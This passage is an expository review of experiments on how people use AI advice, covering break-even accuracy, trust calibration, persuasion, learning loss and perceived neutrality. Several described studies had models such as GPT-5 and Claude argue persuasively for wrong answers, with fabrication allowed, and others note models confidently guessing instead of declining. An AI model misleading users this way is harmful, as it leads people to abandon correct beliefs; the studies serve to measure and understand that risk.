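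This break-even point is lower than 46%, the share of puzzles participants got right on their own. An AI that was right 40% of the time would do worse than they did, yet access to it would raise their average slightly, to 47%. If people had copied the AI on a random selection of puzzles and answered the rest themselves, the break-even point would have been exactly 46%, so they must have been selective in some way. They may have opened the chat mainly on puzzles they would have failed anyway, where a wrong answer would not lower their score. They may also have judged the AI's answers critically, and there is some evidence of this in Study 1, where they rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers but only 7.3% of its right ones. Participants therefore did scrutinize the answers, though weakly, and "surrender" is too strong a word for what some of them did.

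The break-even point differs between tasks. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted during each question with an adviser who argued sometimes for the right option and sometimes for the wrong one. The adviser was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, whom the researchers paid to be persuasive. We can do the same calculation for each of these groups and for Shaw and Nave's studies, this time with unrounded figures.

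| Study | Correct alone | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude as adviser | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 55% |
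| Liu and colleagues, human adviser | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 50% |

The better people do alone, the more accurate the AI has to be before it helps them. In Study 3, money and feedback seem to raise the break-even point because they made people better at using the AI but improved their unaided reasoning even more. The two Study 3 figures are rough because each participant solved only one puzzle without AI. Each figure could easily be off by nearly 20 points in either direction.

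In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes a good AI system as one that helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. Such a system would have a break-even point of zero. None of the advisers in the table, human or AI, had a break-even point close to zero.

A high average can also hide the harm. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people in Study 1 would be expected to solve about 67% of the puzzles, compared with 46% alone. But on the 10% it got wrong, they would still do worse than if they had never had the AI. The higher average might not make up for this if those puzzles were the most important ones.

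The calculation also assumes that people would treat the advice the same way however often it was right. Shaw and Nave's AI was wrong about half the time. People who had used a much more accurate AI for months might check it less, in which case the 31% would understate the damage from each remaining error.

### Learning from an adviser's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people adjust their trust to an adviser's record. In each of four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. On the first four, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful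 one always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers used the fifth question to measure how much this record mattered. The AI advisers were GPT-4.5 and, in the last experiment, GPT-5. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to make things up.

Experiment 3 is the best test because participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. For the fifth question, Jones and colleagues picked one that the participant had answered correctly and very confidently (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each earlier question, 67% gave up their correct answer when the adviser had been right every time, compared with 21% when it had been wrong every time.

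Among students who had received no feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded 38% and the unhelpful one 48%. This difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that students preferred the unhelpful adviser. But giving four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce that adviser's influence. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 3% of these students would have changed their answers by chance.

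Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but seems to have made them more vulnerable to the helpful one, which did the most damage, at 67%, among students who had seen proof that it was reliable. This is a problem for the break-even calculation, because as an AI becomes more accurate and people notice, we should expect its rare mistakes to mislead a larger share of them.

People were even easier to sway when they were unsure. In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant was unsure about. With feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded 95% of participants and the unhelpful one 61%. Without feedback, advisers persuaded about 90% of participants, whatever the adviser's record. These high figures may partly reflect chance, as Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of such unsure participants in Experiment 1 would have switched by chance. Still, most participants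 who had feedback on the unhelpful adviser took its advice, even though they knew it had been wrong all four times before and rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

The students without feedback in Experiment 3 often resisted false claims. When they disagreed with the adviser on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 48% if it was arguing for the wrong one. But they did not hold the false claims against the adviser afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to decide that the adviser is unreliable, unless somebody confirms it. In ordinary use, people usually don't get that confirmation. For example, a user who gets wrong advice about a job application may never hear why they were turned down.

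On the fifth question in Experiment 3, the AI persuaded 42% of students who had a conversation with it, compared with 17% of those who saw only a single line stating which answer was correct. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference came from the AI's fluency, its arguments or the chance to ask questions.

These results probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary chatbot in some respects. An ordinary chatbot's errors are usually accidental, whereas these models were told to defend a position and could say anything that helped. Jones and colleagues paid nobody for correct answers, so participants had little reason to resist. The researchers also measured people's answers immediately after each conversation, so we don't know whether anyone still believed the wrong answer a week later.

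### AI advisers and human ones

People follow bad advice from other people too. In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for whichever answer the researchers had assigned them. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%. Those figures include many cases where the person already agreed with the adviser. Among people who disagreed with their adviser on the first question, before either adviser had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

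Trust in the AI started high but fell when the AI proved unreliable. By the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

We can't tell from this whether people believed GPT-5 because it was a machine. Nobody told them what they were talking to, though 94% of those with GPT-5 guessed correctly. Its messages were about four times as long as the human ones and contained much more mathematics. Many of the human advisers also knew little about the subject. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Comparing GPT-5 with a physics teacher would be more informative.

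The human advisers in Liu and colleagues' quiz earned money for each success, but Claude was still more persuasive. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer, people gave that answer 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human. The gap was smaller for right answers (88.6% and 85.1%). Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and advisers who used more of them were more persuasive, which suggests that sounding certain helped. But the researchers only counted these words and did not vary them experimentally.

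Claude's advantage shrank during the quiz. With each question, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept its wrong answers, but no less likely to accept its right ones. After people kept a correct answer with at least 80% confidence while Claude argued against it, their overall agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Nothing similar happened with human advisers. Noticing an AI error may have worked like the feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but it can only help people who already know the answers to some of their questions.

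### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An AI's overall accuracy matters less if people can tell which of its answers are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this by showing 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asking how likely each answer was to be correct.

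The study measured how often people trusted a randomly chosen right answer more than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who can't tell them apart would score 50%, and someone who always can would score 100%. People who read the models' normal explanations scored about 59–60%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored about 75–78%. So the probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations didn't convey much of it.

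Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is some of the best evidence for the worry that fluent prose persuades people more than it should, because the researchers varied the length of the explanations but kept the questions the same. People did sensibly trust an answer less when its explanation began with "I am not sure".

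Some participants also answered multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the AI's answer. They agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time, so overruling it made them slightly less accurate on average. The questions were hard and covered specialist subjects in which most participants had no training. Independent judgement is only useful to people who know something about the question, and an instruction to "think critically" doesn't provide that knowledge.

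Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that were difficult for the models, which answered only about 50–63% correctly. Participants who expected the models to be as accurate as usual would have looked overconfident partly because the questions were harder. But this doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People also misjudge how well they do with an AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people logic questions from the US law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT-4o. According to Renstrom (2026), participants in the first of their two studies answered 20 questions. Those with AI scored about three points higher than people without it, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

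Participants had a reason to judge their performance carefully, because the researchers offered extra money for accurate estimates, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging their performance. In most tests of this kind, the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, but with AI the overestimate was about the same at every level of performance. One plausible reason is that scores depended largely on ChatGPT, so how hard a question felt was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

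### Models that guess and models that decline

Researchers had to plant errors in these experiments partly because the models would otherwise have got many of the questions right. GPT-4o is easily accurate enough on simple puzzles that someone who wants as many correct answers as possible is clearly better off using it, and today's models are better still.

Models still make mistakes on obscure facts, and they sometimes guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly, and has found wide differences between models.

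This rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a rate of 60%, it answers 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16. If the second has a rate of 5%, it answers two wrongly and declines 38. About 29% of the answers a user receives from the first model are then wrong, compared with about 3% from the second.

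A test that only counts correct answers would give these two models the same score, 60 out of 100. It would also give the same score to a user who says "I don't know" and one who confidently repeats a false date, even though the first may look the date up and the second has no reason to.

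## Experiments that take the AI away

Shaw and Nave's participants answered their puzzles with the chat window still open. To find out whether using an AI changes people, researchers need to test them without it.

Suppose one class writes homework essays about admission tests with a chatbot, and a similar class writes them without one. The chatbot class averages 75 marks and the other class 65. A week later, both classes answer a related essay question in an exam hall without a chatbot. The chatbot class averages 58 and the other class 62. The chatbot improved the homework but left the students slightly worse at writing essays on their own, which the homework marks alone would not have shown.

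The important comparison is between 58 and 62. We learn very little from the fall from 75 to 58, because almost anybody does worse after losing a helper. A cyclist slows down when an electric bike's battery runs out, but to learn whether relying on the battery has weakened their legs, you would have to compare them with someone who had ridden an ordinary bike over the same distance. Researchers also use unaided tests to see whether people keep an AI's bias after they stop using it, but the experiments below are about skill and knowledge.

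### Fractions and reading passages

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who used Claude as a quiz adviser.)

In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right one immediately. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning for the last three problems. Everyone could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved. On the three unaided problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

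These figures probably exaggerate the effect because of the people the researchers left out. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed only 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the control group, so the remaining controls were probably already better at fractions. In the most extreme case, where everyone removed would have scored zero, both groups would have averaged about 55%. The true gap is presumably between zero and 17 points.

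Liu and colleagues designed Experiment 2 to fix this problem. 667 people first attempted three easy fraction problems without help, and those who got all three wrong or failed an attention check were excluded. The researchers lost similar shares of both groups (11.7% and 12.9%). The control group also had a sidebar, with worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost GPT-5.

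In Experiment 2, the AI group solved 71% of the unaided problems and the control group 77%. That is roughly one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The effect size (d) is −0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to −0.03, so the real effect could be moderate or close to nothing. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that AI assistance hurts unaided performance, but only weakly supports the claim that it makes people give up.

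Experiment 3 used reading questions like those in the SAT. Each gave two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video gaming is a sport, and asked how one writer would respond to the other. This is much closer to critical thinking than fractions are. The AI group answered five questions with GPT-5 and then three without it. They got 76% of the unaided questions right, compared with 89% for the control group. They also skipped more (8% compared with 1%), counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. But the experiment was small, with 168 people in the analysis, and it checked their reading ability beforehand with only one easy question.

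### People who asked for answers

At the end of Experiment 2, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved unaided | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, so the groups may have differed from the start. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that asking for answers causes the harm or that asking for hints is safe.

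The 37 people who ignored the AI worked through the problems without help, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the unaided problems, compared with the control group's 77%. Having a chatbot and not using it can hardly make anyone better at fractions, so these people were probably more able or more interested to begin with. If so, the people who asked for answers were probably less able or less interested than average, and would have scored below 77% even if they had never seen the AI.

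All these groups did about equally well on the three fraction problems at the start, but this is only weak evidence that they were similar. The problems were as easy as 2/3 × 1/2, and people who do equally well on those may differ a lot in how they handle a problem with several steps, or in how hard they are willing to try. To measure the harm properly, we would need to compare the people who asked for answers with the controls who *would* have asked if they could, and nobody knows who those controls were.

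### Tests in schools and universities

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that took AI away from school pupils. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics.

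One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a plain version of GPT-4 much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints written by teachers instead of full solutions. Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. The pupils then took an exam without laptops. Those who had practised with GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had used textbooks, and the researchers concluded that these pupils had used the AI as a "crutch".

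GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, so people often cite the study in favour of redesigned tutors. But pupils who used it did no better in the exam than pupils who used textbooks, although their practice grades had more than doubled. For both versions, practice grades were a poor guide to exam results.

The pupils sat these exams in the same session as the practice. *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) tested students after a much longer delay. In late 2024, 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a short presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and half were told to use only books, articles and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, 85 of them took a surprise test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right, compared with 68.5% for the other group (d = −0.68).

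This is the longest delay in any of these experiments, but the result is hard to interpret. The ChatGPT group reported studying for 3.2 hours on average and the others for 5.8. If learning is proportional to study time, the ChatGPT group would have had to learn about 80% more per hour to learn as much as the others. Barcaui adjusted for study time and still found a gap of 6.5 points, down from 11. But the students estimated their own hours, and adjusting for an inaccurate measure of study time removes only part of the effect of study time.

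The study also can't show that ChatGPT users forgot more. Barcaui draws a steeper forgetting curve for them, but gave no test straight after the studying and assumed that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group may instead have learned less in the first place. Nobody monitored whether the students in the other group avoided AI. Each student also presented one topic while the test covered all of them, so some questions may have been about material a student knew only from classmates' talks.

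### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with a design that avoids several of these problems. In spring 2025, 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, and those students had ChatGPT open in front of them, running GPT-4o. Proctors watched both groups. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they returned for a second test and essay, both unannounced and again without AI.

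Students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the immediate test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher than the control group, which averaged 50.0%. If AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the week-later one would occur about 7% of the time, so the lasting benefit is likely but not certain. Graders also gave the AI group slightly higher marks for the unaided essay, with similar uncertainty.

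Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out rule-breakers reduces the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how one identifies them. No one broke the rules a week later.

Both groups used nearly all of their 35 minutes, so AI did not shorten their study time. The AI group spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes caution that they measured learning per unit of study time, so their results don't imply that AI will raise learning overall. A student at home can stop when the essay looks finished, as Barcaui's students may have done.

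Contractor and Reyes also compared students by how they had used the AI. Students who had it do the work scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than the control group on their first essay, but had lost the whole advantage a week later. Students who used it mainly for explanations were still ahead on the test after a week. This fits the pattern in Liu and colleagues' Experiment 2 and has the same weakness, because the students chose how to use the AI.

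The groups were also tiny. Only 9% of AI users, about half a dozen students, belonged purely to the group that had AI do the work. The sorting also varied with the method. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes used a language model to read the chat logs and put 32% of users in that group. In the October version, a research assistant read the logs and moved most of those users into a mixed group.

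Randomised evidence is better, though still patchy. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which researchers steered learners at random towards different uses of the same AI. In four of them, including Bastani and colleagues' comparison of the two chatbots, steering people towards working with the AI raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two it made no clear difference. So how people use an AI probably affects what they learn, but we can't trust the size of the gaps between people who chose their own way of using it.

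### Programmers and logic puzzles

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they had never used. Some had an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. On a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group averaged about 50% and the others 67% (d = 0.74). The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

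Shen and Tamkin found from screen recordings that developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it do the coding. But each group had only a few people and, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, the developers chose how to use the assistant. The overall comparison is more reliable because developers were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant.

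Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people the same kind of problem before and after the AI, which makes the design especially useful for separating lost skill from missed practice. The 124 participants used five logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, and then alone again. The "AI" was a simple simulation that revealed the position of one object per request and was always right. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point.

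All three groups got faster. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This is the order we would expect if help replaces practice, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Final accuracy was about the same in every group. The clearest difference was in the time taken per puzzle at the end, which was 112 seconds for people who had had cheap help and 92 for those who had never had any.

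Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of the middle phase thinking before they asked for help improved more. How often people asked made no detectable difference once the researchers adjusted for initial ability. It is plausible that help does harm when people ask for it before thinking, but this is another correlation, and keener people may both think for longer and improve more. About 40% of the people who could ask for help never did, so the experiment was less likely to detect harm than its size suggests.

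### The MIT brain-recording study

The best-known study on this subject is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna, Eugene Hauptmann and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 54 people to write essays in three sessions while wearing an EEG cap, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Eighteen people wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which nine former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and nine people who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

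Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, roughly how well the activity at one electrode predicts the activity at another. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when the group later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues coined the term "cognitive debt" for this reduced engagement.

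Most of this evidence comes from the first three sessions, when people still had their tools. Having ChatGPT write a paragraph is a different task from composing one, so we should expect brain activity to differ. Only the fourth session tested people without their tools, and it involved nine people.

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They add that Kosmyna and colleagues may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, and did not clearly explain how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. Another criticism is that Kosmyna and colleagues judged engagement partly by counting the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. A group can have fewer of these without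 having weaker brain activity overall, and in some frequency bands the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search-engine group.

The behavioural results also have problems. According to Stanković and colleagues, the paper contradicts itself on which switched group was better at quoting its essays. Quoting one sentence is also a poor test of understanding an argument. The search-engine group quoted about as accurately as the group without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that more delegation adds to a debt.

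The fourth session also had no proper comparison group, because nobody in it wrote alone after writing alone in the first three sessions. The former ChatGPT users can only be compared with people in earlier sessions, who were writing on prompts that were new to them.

On the project's website, Kosmyna and colleagues asked people not to describe their findings as "brain rot" or "brain damage" and answered "No" to the question of whether chatbots make us dumber. In the paper, they call for longer-term studies and accept that dividing the writing task into stages would make the recordings easier to interpret. These statements correct the exaggerated headlines but don't resolve the statistical objections. The study justifies a larger experiment, and it adds little to what the unaided tests already show.

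### Comparing the results

In the table, a negative effect means people who had used AI did worse without it than people who hadn't used it. The figure for Bastani and colleagues is the conversion Contractor and Reyes give in their July version.

| Experiment | People | Delay | After AI | Without AI | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions 1 | 305 | None | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
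| Liu and colleagues, fractions 2 | 585 | None | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | None | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Nearly 1,000 in three groups | Same session | 17% lower grades | | −0.19 |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Minutes | 50% | 67% | −0.74 |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 | Minutes | Similar accuracy | | Near zero for accuracy |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Minutes | 64% | 56% | +0.28 |
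| Contractor and Reyes | 205 | One week | 54% | 50% | +0.21 |
| Barcaui | 85 | 45 days | 57.5% | 68.5% | −0.68 |

The largest losses come from small experiments, or from the fraction experiment with uneven exclusions. Small studies produce extreme results more often, and researchers and journals are more likely to publish those results. In the two largest experiments that found harm, the loss was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which seems a better guess for a plain chatbot that gives out answers.

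The table also makes AI look worse than the wider literature does. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those studies used AI designed for teaching, so the average is better evidence about good tutoring software than about the chatbots most people use. Still, it shows that using AI doesn't always make people learn less.

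Fixed study time may be one reason Middlebury's students gained when others lost. Another may be that they earned lottery tickets for correct test answers, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants got the same pay however they did. Over half of the Middlebury students with access asked the AI to explain concepts, while most people in Liu and colleagues' AI group wanted answers. The tasks differed as well. A clear explanation can teach someone what carbon capture is, but people learn to multiply fractions mostly by practising. No experiment has varied all of these separately, so we don't know which matters most.

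### Lost skill, missed practice or less effort

A person can do badly on an unaided test because they have lost a skill, never practised enough to acquire it, or aren't trying. The experiments provide almost no evidence for the first explanation, although headlines about AI making people stupid imply it.

To show that someone has lost a skill, we need to know that they once had it. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had never seen the library before, so they had no skill with it to lose. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, which measured the same skill before and after, every group improved. In Liu and colleagues' Experiment 2, people who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the initial ones, but most of the final problems were harder. Someone who can add two fractions at the start but can't solve a two-step problem at the end hasn't necessarily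 lost a skill.

Missed practice explains more of the findings. In Experiment 2, the first unaided problem was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, which everyone had already seen while the AI was available, so control participants who had worked it out a few minutes earlier had an advantage over people who had copied the answer. Missed practice also accounts for the shorter study hours in Brazil and for the Turkish pupils who did well in practice but badly in the exam.

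The difference matters because missed practice should be easier to put right than a damaged ability to learn. A person who skipped ten fraction problems can still do them later. Researchers could test this by letting the AI group practise without AI for as long as the controls had, then retesting both groups. If the AI group caught up, the AI would have delayed their learning but not damaged their ability to learn. A delay can still harm a pupil whose class has moved on to algebra.

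Lower effort probably contributed too, at least in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments. Skipped problems counted as wrong, and skips account for roughly half the gap in both Experiment 1 (about 9 of 17 points) and Experiment 2 (about 3 of 6). Some people may have skipped problems because they couldn't solve them, in which case missed practice would explain those skips too.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either. A simpler possibility is that the AI group was annoyed at suddenly losing something very useful, while the control group lost only a list of solutions they had already seen. If annoyance was the cause, it might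 wear off within the hour, and paying people for correct answers might remove it at once. Neither annoyance nor a shift in expectations would easily explain a difference after 45 days.

### From minutes to years

Most participants in these experiments used an AI for less than an hour, so we can't estimate the effect of years of use by multiplying the results. If 15 minutes with GPT-5 lowered a person's score on fraction problems by six points every day, someone who started at 77% would score zero within two weeks.

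But the effect could grow more slowly. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a cycle that Choudhuri and colleagues proposed after surveying 299 science and engineering students. Students who delegate get worse at working alone, which gives them more reason to delegate. The theory of offloading predicts something similar, because people who doubt their own ability ask for help more often.

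It could also shrink if people learn which uses help them, and there is a hint of this at Middlebury. Control students guessed that AI would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real gain. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the truth. Users who know what a tool can do for them can better decide when not to use it, though they may not act on that knowledge.

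A few records cover longer periods. *PAUSE* reports on 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on problems that AI can easily solve, and they later did worse on questions they had to answer under supervision. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests.

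These records fit the idea that AI harms skills by replacing practice, and that people who keep practising avoid this harm. But nobody assigned the users to AI at random, and the elite programmers may have differed from the rest in many other ways. The records also mostly cover people who were still learning. Testing whether AI weakens a skill that someone already has requires studies of experienced workers, such as doctors who have used AI for months and then work without it.

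A school year would be long enough to test the competing predictions about learners. Researchers could randomly choose which classes use a chatbot for homework, and test every pupil without it at the start of the year, at the end and again some months later. If the harm builds up, the gap in scores between the two groups should widen during the year. If the harm is only missed practice, the gap should close once both groups have done the same amount of practice.

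## Experiments on whether people see AI as neutral

Someone who copies a chatbot's answer may be saving effort, or may believe that machines are neutral. Researchers usually test for that belief by giving everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. Suppose 200 people read identical paragraphs on admission tests. Researchers tell half of them that a chatbot wrote the paragraphs and the other half that a professor of education did, then ask everyone to rate how biased the author is. Any difference between the average ratings must come from the label or from chance. The machine heuristic predicts that the chatbot will get the lower bias rating, while the fluency theory predicts no difference.

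Comparing real AI texts with real human ones would mix the effects of the label and the writing, which can work in opposite directions. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a study of vaccination messages in which readers who didn't know the sources rated the AI-written messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, while readers who knew the sources preferred the agency's.

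Swapping labels also has drawbacks. Researchers have to deceive some participants about who wrote the text, and not everyone believes the label. The result depends on which human the chatbot is compared with. If readers find a chatbot less biased than a professor, that could reflect trust in chatbots or just distrust of professors.

### Arguments from the other side

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,116 people, who each read a message that went against their own view. In the first, on universal healthcare, some participants thought ChatGPT had written the message, and others thought another participant had. In the second, the supposed human author was an expert on the topic.

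| Average rating | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Intent to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |

People rated ChatGPT better than the human on every measure, even when the human was an expert. ChatGPT's ratings for bias and intent to persuade hardly changed between the two experiments, and its lead grew because people were more suspicious of the expert than of a fellow participant. This comparison is rough because each experiment used different people, but it suggests that ChatGPT benefited partly from distrust of the human. People still gave ChatGPT fairly high ratings for wanting to persuade them, so they did not see it as completely neutral.

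The other two experiments compared Google's Bard with a social media influencer on vaccination, and Google's PaLM 2 with an advocacy group on gun control. People said they were more receptive to the message, and more willing to share it, when they thought an AI had written it. In the gun-control experiment, they also felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side (40.5 compared with 36.0 on a "feeling thermometer"). These comparisons made it easy for the AI to do better, because an advocacy group, for example, exists to persuade people.

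In the Stanford Graduate School of Business article *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala explains that the team expected people to be more open to messages labelled as AI-written because people believe AI has no persuasive intent or inherent bias. The team sees the effect as a possible remedy for polarisation. It could equally make readers less guarded against a slanted message than they would be if it came from a campaigner. Lu and colleagues describe their evidence that AI labels change attitudes as preliminary, so the experiments mainly show that people listen more willingly.

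### Experiments in which the AI label backfired

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected a similar advantage for AI but found the opposite. They recruited Americans and Britons with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and analysed data from 554 who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. One group debated their theory for three rounds with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, knowing it was an AI. A second group debated with the same model but thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A third group chatted with the model about the fire service.

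Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 when the chatbot was labelled as an AI and by about 13 when it was labelled as a human. They rated the AI as *less* neutral than the supposed human (d = −0.52) and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide. Participants who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more, but they gave that rating after the debate, so some may have called the chatbot biased because it had failed to convince them.

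Ballot and colleagues also left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of that group. Those who remained may have been unusually trusting, which would exaggerate the advantage of the human label. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier experiment that used nearly the same method but covered conspiracy theories of all kinds, and the debates worked about equally well under either label. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about AI when their health is involved, and that bad experiences and news coverage have made them warier of it in general.

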